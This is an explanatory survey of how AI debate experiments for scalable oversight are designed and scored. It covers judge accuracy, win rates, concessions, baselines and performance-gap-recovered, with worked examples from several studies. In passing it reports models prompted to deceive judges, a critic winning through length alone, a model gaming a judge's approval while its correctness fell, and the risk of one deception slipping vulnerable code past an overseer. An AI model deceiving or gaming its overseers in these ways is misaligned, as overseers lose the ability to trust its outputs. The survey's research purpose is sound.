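# How AI debate experiments are designed and measured

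## What a debate experiment is

An AI debate experiment tests a way of supervising AI systems. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct. Debaters and judges can be people or language models. Researchers run these experiments because they expect AI systems to give answers that no human supervisor can check directly, and they want to know whether a supervisor could still identify the right answer by hearing two systems argue against each other. The broader problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check is called scalable oversight.

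A debate experiment uses a question with two answers, one right and one wrong. The debater who defends the right answer is called the correct side, and the opponent is called the incorrect side (older papers say "honest" and "dishonest"). The judge reads the transcript of their arguments and gives a verdict, often with a probability attached. The experimenter also has a label marking the correct answer, which the judge does not see before deciding. Nobody has such a label in the situations debate is ultimately meant for, but in an experiment it is used to measure judge accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the label over many questions.

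### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea. It starts from how people teach machines what they want. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. Other tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, are too hard for a person to perform but easy enough to grade. In still harder tasks, the person cannot grade the result either, because the flaw in an answer is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point the flaw out, but that criticism might be wrong, so somebody has to be able to answer it, and continuing this exchange of criticisms and answers produces a debate.

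In their version, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because each agent had a reason to raise whatever hurt the other's answer.

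Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and an AI system that learns to win debates learns to be honest. If it fails, for example because a lie takes one sentence and its refutation takes a page that the judge cannot follow, the same training teaches the system to lie better. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

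They also gave a mathematical analogy for why debate might settle harder questions than grading can. In the analogy, a fast algorithm *H* that can only check things replaces the human. If one agent offers an answer *x* to a question *q* and *H* checks it, the system can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds", a class called NP. If an opponent may reply with any *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds". If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the system can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is far larger. The result assumes that both players play perfectly, which is important when interpreting the experiments.

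### One question, two procedures

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. The debates used science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge starts by stating a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns. The judge updates the probabilities each time and may end the debate after any round. A debater's speech can have at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotation. The software highlights these quotations so the judge knows they are in the story.

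One of their questions is about *The Cool War*, in which a Russian agent named Pashkov and an American rival, Colonel James, have surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

The judge began at 50% for each debater. Debater A quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of small arms, complain of having "been framed by a fat little Russian". Debater B quoted from the arms sale, where Pashkov tells his buyers that "we favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge moved to 70% for B, wrongly objecting that A's evidence never mentioned arms. In the next round, A pointed out the error and added a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge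 conceded the mistake, moved to 60% for A, and asked A to explain how buying arms amounted to being framed and B to quote the sale in full.

A answered that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, and quoted a later report that the invoice had been found. B quoted the sale as asked, but the quote included the lines in which Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge ended the debate there, assigning 99% to A and noting that all of A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested it.

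In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge knows it may be wrong. The judge and the consultant take turns until the judge ends the exchange. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's ratings, in which a model may learn to sound right to raters who cannot tell whether it is. Whether that makes consultancy a fair comparison is disputed.

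A different judge considered the Pashkov question with a consultant who defended answer B. The consultant relied on the same line about disturbance near the United States, and the judge stayed at 50% for four speeches. Then the judge asked what a dishonest debater would quote in favour of A. The consultant offered the arrest of the Cubans but described it as Pashkov losing his partners, and left out their complaint about being framed. One of the consultant's long quotations included the theft of the invoice, but there was no opposing debater to explain what it meant. After eleven speeches the judge voted for B at 60%, noting that "evidence could be being hidden". Michael and colleagues picked this pair of transcripts for the contrast, so it illustrates the procedures but doesn't show how often either one works.

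Experiments with model debaters usually follow a more rigid schedule. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed debates at three rounds. In each round, both models wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge read the transcript after the debate ended. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge could also comment after each round. They ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so the advice was right half the time without random assignment.

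### What the judge lacks

The judge of the Pashkov debate may have been as clever as the debaters but did not have the story. This information asymmetry lets an experimenter put the same model in both roles and still have an expert and a non-expert. The experimenter can also control how much the judge sees. The stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged 27,700 characters, so a full round of quotation could reveal about 1.8% of one. The judge must be able to trust the quotations, since otherwise the incorrect side could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true. Khan and colleagues therefore gave their models a tool that compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified or unverified.

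An earlier experiment limited judges' time with the passage instead of their access to it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges only 90 seconds with the passage. Judges also saw one written argument for each answer, with supporting excerpts but no rebuttals.

Future AI systems will probably differ from their supervisors in more than what they have read, so hiding a text from the judge reproduces only part of the gap between them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) called the hidden text an artificial limit on the judge, and added tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge where judge and debaters see the same material. In these tasks, the gap is a capability asymmetry, created by using stronger models as debaters than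 as judges.

That is closer to the real problem but harder to set up well, because the experimenters have to show that the debater is more capable than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had each model attempt the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, their debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, another of their debaters solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%, a much smaller gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used public benchmark rankings as evidence that their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was more capable than the models judging it. They acknowledge that this measure is limited, and a lead on general benchmarks is weaker evidence than a lead on the questions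 under debate. For human judges, they recruited people without expertise in the topics.

The type of asymmetry affects how a good result can be interpreted. When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can help just by relaying parts of it, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the reported benefit of debate comes from this retrieval. If nothing is hidden, the debaters have to help the judge reason about material the judge can already see.

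### Self-play and cross-play

An experimenter also has to decide who debates whom. In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so they are equally skilled. If the judge favours the correct side over many questions, the most likely reason is that the truth is easier to defend. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in self-play debates.

Cross-play pairs different debaters to find out which of them persuades judges more often. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer that debater defends. Since one answer may be easier to defend than the other, Khan and colleagues ran each match twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. They put 20 debaters through a tournament on one set of questions and measured self-play accuracy on another. Researchers can compute a win rate without labels, which matters if they hope to use debate on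 questions that have none.

In this literature, "self-play" also refers to training a model against copies of itself, as programs for chess and Go have done. A steady win rate can be misleading in this kind of training, because two players who improve at the same speed each keep winning about half their games. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by playing versions of their model from one stage of training against versions from slightly earlier and later stages.

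### Prompted debaters and trained debaters

Most debate experiments involve no training. The experimenter prompts an existing model with the rules of the game and an answer to argue for, then collects its arguments. The 2018 proposal was to train the debaters with the judge's verdicts as the reward, so that they learn whatever behavior the game rewards.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to win debates. At each turn the model produced two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. The experimenters used the judge's confidence at the end of each version to determine which speech had served its side better. Training then made speeches like the better one more likely. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had a single model both write solutions to mathematics problems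 and criticize them. A weaker judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither team used the correct answers to set the rewards in these debates.

Experiments with prompted models are a proxy for this, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge about their own. The theory applies only to debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged, and a model that has only been given the rules of debate in a prompt is far from that point. Developers have also trained the available models to be honest, which may make it harder for the copy assigned the wrong answer to defend it. And a prompted model has had no chance to learn which tactics mislead the particular judge. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues (2026), a critic without a word limit learned to win through length alone.

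Khan and colleagues used a method between prompting and training. Their debaters wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model chose the most persuasive, which puts some pressure on the debater to win without changing the model. The reasons for prompting are mostly that it costs less than training and can be done first. Kenton and colleagues (2024) thought it sensible to check how debate works with existing models before using it for training.

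The main studies differ in nearly all of these respects, which is one reason their results are hard to compare. "Hidden" in the table means the debaters could read a text the judge could not.

| Study | Year | Debaters | Judges | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 2022 | 14 freelance writers | 194 crowd workers | QuALITY, 90 seconds with the passage | 2,944 arguments; three judges per question |
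| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | People; GPT-4 | People (19 participants debated and judged) | QuALITY, hidden | 413 debates and consultancies |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo and four other models | Four models; 21 people | QuALITY, hidden | Models: 691 questions. People: 47 test questions, 953 test judgements |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | Mainly Gemini Pro 1.5 | Four models, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 | Nine tasks, three of them hidden | 128 questions per task |
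| Arnesen and colleagues | 2024 | Llama-3-8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | QuALITY, hidden | 1,252 training and 433 test questions |
| Elasky and colleagues | 2026 | Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 | A weaker model for each debater | Programming; ARC-AGI-2 | 976 and 120 problems |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Competition-style mathematics | Eight votes per exchange |
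| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Non-expert people; weaker models | Ten science and technology topics | 100 pairs of statements; 507 human and over 75,000 model decisions |

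## Judge accuracy and the correct side's win rate

Experimenters compute judge accuracy and win rates from the same list of verdicts. The two are equal in some debates, but in others one can rise while the other falls, so it matters which one a study reports and which one the researchers used to choose their debaters.

### The two measures in symbols

Take *N* questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. Write *c*ᵢ for the correct answer to question *i*, and *v*ᵢ for the answer the judge picks. Judge accuracy is then

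*A* = (number of questions where *v*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ) / *N*

If debater X defends the correct answer *c*ᵢ to every question and debater Y defends the wrong one, X wins exactly when the judge is right. X's win rate in these debates, written *C*(X, Y), therefore equals *A*.

Judge accuracy equals the correct side's win rate, however skilled or honest the debaters are, because exactly one side defends the correct answer and the judge has to choose between the two sides. This equality doesn't hold in the format that Elasky and colleagues used, where a critic may agree with the proposer and both can win or lose together. Experiments of that kind need other measures, such as F1 scores.

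A debater's own win rate is a different quantity, because it covers both assignments. When Y defends the correct answer, X wins whenever the judge is wrong. X's win rate against Y, averaged over the two sides, is therefore

*W*(X, Y) = ½ [*C*(X, Y) + 1 − *C*(Y, X)]

while judge accuracy over the same debates is

*A* = ½ [*C*(X, Y) + *C*(Y, X)]

The first formula depends on the difference between the two correct-side win rates, and the second depends on their sum. Suppose X beats Y 80% of the time when X has the correct answer and 40% of the time when X has the wrong one.

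| Match | X wins | Y wins | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X defends the correct answer | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| X defends the wrong answer | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 40% | 70% |

We can learn little about the judge from X's win rate of 60%. Suppose X argues for the correct answer in half of its debates. If X wins 60% of the time whether it argues for the correct answer or the wrong one, the judge is right only half the time, which is no better than chance. If X always wins with the correct answer and wins 20% of the time with the wrong one, its win rate is still 60%, but judge accuracy is 90%.

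In self-play, X and Y are the same model, so the two correct-side win rates cancel and *W* is always 50%. Judge accuracy can still be anything from 0% to 100%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses this constraint to identify overconfidence. If two copies of a model each estimate their chance of winning at above 50%, at least one is overconfident, and no judge is needed to establish that.

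For this reason, Arnesen and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, measured judge accuracy in self-play and win rates in a tournament. A debater won a question if the judge's confidence in its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides, was above 50%. A debater that gets 90% when arguing for the correct answer and 20% when arguing for the wrong one averages 55%, so it wins the question even though the judge favored its opponent in one of the two debates. They then converted the results into ratings.

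### When the incorrect side gives up

High judge accuracy in self-play is evidence that the truth is easier to defend, but only if the debater assigned the wrong answer argued hard for it. Language models often don't, because they are trained to be honest and may concede that their opponent is right. A concession makes the judge's decision easy and raises accuracy, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge would be against a determined liar, which would not concede.

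Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants, 2023 models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, often conceded even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. They called this a self-defeating bias. The models conceded far more often when arguing for the incorrect answer. A model that conceded every time it was assigned the wrong answer would produce a judge accuracy of 100%. Khan and colleagues point out that a protocol relying on such concessions is useless when nobody has labels and the model doesn't know the correct answer.

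If the incorrect side concedes in a share *k* of debates, the judge always accepts the concession, and accuracy in the remaining debates is *a*, then overall accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*. With *a* at 70%, concessions in a tenth of debates raise overall accuracy to 73%. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of their consultant prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. That adds about one point to an accuracy of 70%, which is too little to produce a large result by itself. But an experimenter who tries many prompts and keeps whichever gives the best accuracy will tend to keep every change that makes the model concede more readily.

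Khan and colleagues tried giving the incorrect side a separate prompt with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy improved, usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. If they had looked only at accuracy, they could have concluded that debate works especially well against debaters prompted to deceive.

They advise tuning debaters on persuasiveness, averaged over both sides, and never on judge accuracy. The example of X and Y shows why. Suppose a new prompt makes X concede in a quarter of the debates where it has the wrong answer, including some it would have won. Its win rate on that side drops from 40% to 30%, so judge accuracy in those debates rises from 60% to 70%. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but X's overall win rate falls from 60% to 55%. A researcher would therefore adopt the new prompt if selecting on accuracy but reject it if selecting on win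 rate.

Khan and colleagues gave both sides identical prompts apart from the answer to defend. To reduce concessions, they inserted a message, written as if by the model, confirming its assigned answer, and they gave it a private scratchpad for planning its argument. They also noticed that a better prompt can leave accuracy unchanged because it makes the model more persuasive on both sides. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the debaters have improved.

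Even so, persuasiveness does not measure truth. Khan and colleagues' judge model preferred longer arguments, so a debater could win more often by writing more. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's approval with no critic present, the approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Researchers who choose debaters by win rate therefore still need the labels to measure accuracy.

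Concessions remain a concern with newer models. Carro and colleagues, who used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters, worried that two debaters tuned to be truthful would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. They therefore required each side to argue in line with a broader true or false belief about the topic. In a debate on American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, the incorrect side had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed.

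Even without conceding, a debater can also be at a disadvantage when it argues against its own beliefs. In an earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues measured models' beliefs before the debates and found that models persuaded judges more often when defending those beliefs. Yet in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs were rated higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance. The questions were subjective, so judge accuracy could not be measured. If the effect carries over to factual questions, some of the correct side's advantage comes from the model believing the correct answer, and that part would disappear on questions where the model is mistaken.

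### Accuracy split by side

Consultancy accuracy is an average over two quite different situations, because the judge should agree with an honest consultant and resist a dishonest one. Write *h* for the share of honest consultancies in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer, and *d* for the same share when the consultant is dishonest. If both kinds are equally common,

*A* = ½ [*h* + (1 − *d*)]

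Michael and colleagues reported an overall judge accuracy of 74% with human consultants and 80% with GPT-4 consultants, but accuracy varied with the consultant's honesty. Judges were right in only 60% of sessions with dishonest human consultants. If honest and dishonest sessions were about equally common, the overall figure implies that judges were right in roughly 88% of the honest ones. The pattern was reversed with GPT-4, where judges were right 87% of the time when the model was dishonest and 74% when it was honest.

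GPT-4 was a bad liar. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch it in a clumsy falsehood or get it to argue well for the other answer, and that either was a strong sign it had the wrong side. When GPT-4 was honest, judges saw no such sign and wondered whether it was hiding something. We can therefore infer very little from the 80% about a consultant that can lie as well as a person.

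The samples are small. There were 76 consultancies with GPT-4, so if GPT-4 was honest in half of them, the difference between 87% and 74% is about five verdicts and could be chance. The difference between 60% with dishonest people and 87% with dishonest GPT-4 is twice as large and much less likely to be chance, and the argument depends mainly on it.

An uneven mix of sides can also distort average accuracy. In the human experiment by Khan and colleagues, the consultant's side was random for each judgement, so some judges met more dishonest consultants than others. To compare judges fairly, the researchers computed each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two with equal weight. Accuracy varied greatly between judges when the consultant was wrong, but about as little as in debate when the consultant was correct.

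The formula also limits how accurate a trusting judge can be. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before any fine-tuning as a judge, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant is right half the time, *h* and *d* must add up to 1.44. At best, the judge would accept every honest consultant and 44% of the dishonest ones, which gives an accuracy of 78%. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge partly to remove this tendency, because a judge that believes whoever speaks would have made the test too easy for debate.

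Researchers can't split debate accuracy in the same way, because every debate contains both sides, but they can divide the verdicts by what the judge believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Each change is the share of judges who were corrected minus the share who were misled, so a fall of 1.4 points could mean that few judges changed their minds or that many did, in both directions. The study therefore also tracked harmful reversals of belief, which were less common with debate, and separated consultants who agreed with the judge's initial view from those who opposed it. Similarly, Carro and colleagues designed their experiment so that about half of the judges started with a true general belief about the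 topic and half with a false one, which allowed them to detect persuasion in either direction.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target. Training pushes a model toward whatever earns a higher score, so they think the important question for alignment is whether a protocol gives the model a higher score for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood. Judge accuracy can be high even when a protocol doesn't do this, because today's models tend to tell the truth anyway.

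A protocol can produce high judge accuracy without providing any oversight. In an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, a model picks whichever answer it likes, and the judge believes it with complete certainty. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a weak judge using OpenTrust would score above 90%. That could easily be higher than the judge's accuracy with debate.

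When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let a consultant choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. Under those conditions, the judge's accuracy mostly reflects how often the consultant is right.

The alternative measure is the agent score difference, where "agent" means the model whose incentives are in question. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and *T* is the probability the judge gives that answer at the end. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and *F* is the probability the judge gives to the false answer. Then

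agent score difference = log *T* − log *F*

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive score means the agent does better by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes the agent completely in both runs.

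In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever answer the agent defends, because its copy defends the other one. *F* is then 1 − *T*, so the measure carries the same information as the judge's probability for the true answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept this equivalence. Their objection applies to consultancy and other protocols in which the two runs differ, and to comparisons between those protocols and debate.

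The measures can rank consultancy and debate differently. If a judge believes honest consultants with probability 0.95 and dishonest ones with probability 0.55, the judge's average probability for the truth is 0.70 and the agent score difference is 0.55. If the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.65 after a debate, the average is lower, but the agent score difference is higher, at 0.62.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 maths problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were three stronger models, two of which were tested both with and without a calculator. The researchers used a version of the measure based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero. Four variants of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and four variants of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge that answered without arguments scored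 1.24.

Debate has a large lead over consultancy but a smaller one over the unaided judge. In the squared-error version, the best debate score corresponds to an average probability of about 86% for the true answer, and the unaided judge's score to about 81%. A five-point difference on 100 questions with a single judge model is weak evidence that debate helps the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and their main contribution is the measure.

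There is a good case for keeping accuracy alongside the correct side's win rate. If an experimenter runs consultancy equally often on both sides, accuracy (*A*) already determines the difference between how often honest (*h*) and dishonest (*d*) consultants succeed, because *h* − *d* = 2*A* − 1. OpenTrust is misleading because the agent picks its own side, and assigning sides evenly fixes that without a new measure.

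In a balanced consultancy, the agent score difference adds only a logarithm. Whether the logarithm is appropriate depends on how the model is rewarded. Arnesen and colleagues compared several rewards for training debaters. The model trained on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 41% of its debates against the model trained on the confidence itself. For a model trained on confidence itself, the incentive to be honest is the difference between *T* and *F*.

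Measuring accuracy requires only a verdict from the judge, whereas the agent score difference requires a probability, and many model judges state probabilities that don't match how often they are right. A supervisor who uses verdicts as labels also wants to know how often those verdicts are correct.

Concessions inflate both measures. If the agent concedes whenever it has the false answer, *F* drops towards zero and the logarithmic score grows without limit. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models being able to imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well. The GPT-4 consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment would have looked better than the human ones on either measure because they were bad at lying.

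Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also propose looking at both a protocol's average score and its worst scores. A very capable system might need only one successful deception to do serious damage, such as getting a piece of vulnerable code past its overseer.

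## What the judge's score is compared with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little until we know what it would have been without the debate, which researchers estimate in several ways. In the maths experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, debate beat consultancy by a wide margin and a judge working alone by a narrow one.

The naive baseline is the judge's accuracy with only the question and the answers. The expert baseline is the judge's accuracy with everything the debaters have, such as the full story. Consultancy gives the judge one expert instead of two. Some experimenters also ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate and record the change.

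### The same debates against three baselines

Khan and colleagues measured three of these, for model judges and for people.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive) | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story (expert) | about 92% | 89%, from another study |

Debate beat the naive baseline by 28 points with both model and human judges. It beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges but only 10 with human judges. After a debate, model judges were still about 17 points below the expert baseline, while human judges were one point below it. The benefit of debate therefore depends on the comparison: it helped both kinds of judge equally relative to the naive baseline, helped models about twice as much relative to consultancy, and brought only human judges close to the expert baseline.

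The judge's lead over the naive baseline includes any gain from the quotations alone. A consultant also quotes from the story, so the lead over consultancy is a closer measure of the value of having an opponent. The gap between the judge's score and the expert baseline measures what the judge loses by relying on debaters instead of reading the story.

The human baselines are less reliable than the human debate result. Khan and colleagues took the 89% expert baseline from Pang and colleagues, who created QuALITY and tested people on a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expect the true expert figure to be higher. Their naive human baseline comes from a separate run on 24 questions, none of which were among the 47 used in the debates. Across all their trials with GPT-4 debaters, accuracy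 in ordinary debates ranged from 86% to 92%, with different questions and prompts each time. Different questions might therefore shift the naive baseline by several points, but probably not by the 28 points that separate it from the debate result. The one-point gap between the debate result and the expert baseline is much less reliable.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often combine the naive and expert baselines into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

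*PGR* = (accuracy with debate − naive baseline) / (expert baseline − naive baseline)

It is 0 if debate leaves the judge no better off and 1 if debate is as good as having the debaters' information. For the model judges of Khan and colleagues, using the more exact figures of 75.6% for debate and 92.5% for the expert baseline, the result is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 ≈ 62%

Khan and colleagues report about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. Consultancy recovers only about 13% by the same calculation.

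With human judges, debate recovers 28 of 29 points, or 97%, and consultancy recovers 62%. But if people with the story would really have scored 100% on these questions, the same results mean that debate recovers 70% and consultancy 45%.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that Burns and colleagues defined PGR in 2023 for a different kind of experiment, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The floor there is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. In debate research, the floor and ceiling vary from study to study, so two PGRs may not be comparable.

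Kenton and colleagues (2026), for example, report that debate recovered 45% of the gap. They measured the accuracy of their trained model's mathematics solutions, not of the judge's verdicts. Their floor, 0.7263, is the peak accuracy of a model trained on the judge's approval with no critic. The ceiling, 0.7730, comes from training with an automatic answer checker, and debate training reached 0.7474:

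(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

This floor is high because the model trained without a critic had already learned a good deal from the judge. The judge model alone solved 66.7% of the same problems. If that were the floor, debate would recover 76% of the gap, and training without a critic would recover 56%.

The gap in this experiment is also less than five points, so an error of one point in the debate accuracy moves the PGR by 21 points, compared with about two points in Khan and colleagues' model experiment. Kenton and colleagues give 0.7369 as the lower end of the 95% interval for debate. If that were the true value and the other two accuracies stayed the same, the PGR would be 23%. If instead the ceiling were at the lower end of its interval, 0.7585, the PGR would be 66%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 0.9987,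 so the evidence that debate helped is much stronger than the evidence that it recovered 45% of the gap.

The measure stops being useful when the gap is even narrower. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right alone, 82 with the source text and 81 after debates. The PGR is 50%, but one more correct verdict after debate would make it 100%, and one fewer would make it 0%. If the judge got only 79 right with the text, the PGR would be −100%, even though 81 is higher than both baselines.

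*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the measure invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, and so gives no value for two of its four datasets in one pairing of models. A larger test set helps. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared results on 500 and 5,000 mathematics problems. The weak model scored 11.4% on the smaller set and 9.34% on the larger one, while the ceiling was 19.6% and 20.12%. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling was therefore almost a third wider on the larger set. A model that scored 15% on both sets would have recovered 44% of the gap on the smaller set and 53% on the larger one.

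The formula also fails when the judge and debaters see the same material. The judge already has all the debaters' information, so the naive and expert baselines are equal and the formula divides by zero. An experimenter could use the debater's accuracy as the ceiling instead. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debater correctly answered 84% of the questions in which nothing was hidden. But a judge who hears good arguments on both sides might do better than the debater, so this ceiling is not a true upper limit.

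The safest practice is to report the raw accuracies beside the PGR, because a fall in PGR can be mistaken for a fall in accuracy. Khan and colleagues found, for instance, that more capable judges were slightly more accurate with a consultant, but consultancy's PGR fell because the baselines rose faster.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Judges are usually more accurate with debate than with consultancy, partly because the consultant defends the wrong answer in half the sessions. A consultant who convinced every judge would therefore bring accuracy to exactly 50%.

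This does most damage when the judge already knows something. Suppose a judge working alone gets 80% of questions right. With a consultant, the judge defers on half the questions, chosen without regard to what the judge knows, and keeps to its own view on the rest. Accuracy is then

½ × 50% + ½ × 80% = 65%

If the same judge scores 75% with debate and 65% with consultancy, debate is ten points better than consultancy, but the judge would have scored higher with no help.

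Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy across all their tasks when consultants were assigned to argue for each answer equally often. The results were mixed when they compared debate with direct answering, their name for the naive baseline. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Judges did better still when they read the text themselves.

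When nothing was hidden, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, the model also used for the debaters, did better answering alone than after a debate. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference). For Gemini Pro 1.0, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since both are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Only one of the four judges showed a benefit from debate, and that result was just under the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that debate helps is weak.

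They acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. In their view, strong evidence for debate would require judges to be clearly more accurate with debate than when answering directly and, on questions about a text, as accurate as judges who could read the text. They found neither. They suspect that training had prepared their judge models much better for answering questions than for judging debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

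Consultancy is a weak baseline but still a useful one, because a supervisor might face a system that argues well for whatever it was told to defend. The sessions that go wrong also show how an opponent helps. Khan and colleagues read all the sessions in which a human judge chose wrongly, and found that in 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding such evidence or there was none to find, whereas an opponent in a debate has a reason to produce it.

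Khan and colleagues recommend consultancy as the baseline when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, and the judge's unaided performance when the debaters' only advantage is greater capability. The second recommendation matters more for the long-run purpose of debate, because a supervisor who would do better alone has no reason to consult the debaters. A consultant who chooses which answer to defend is another possible baseline, and is harder to beat when the consultant is usually right.

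### The judge's own earlier answer

Carro and colleagues compared each judge's score after the debate with the same judge's score before it. They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. The topics included nuclear fusion, quantum computers and "mirror" molecules.

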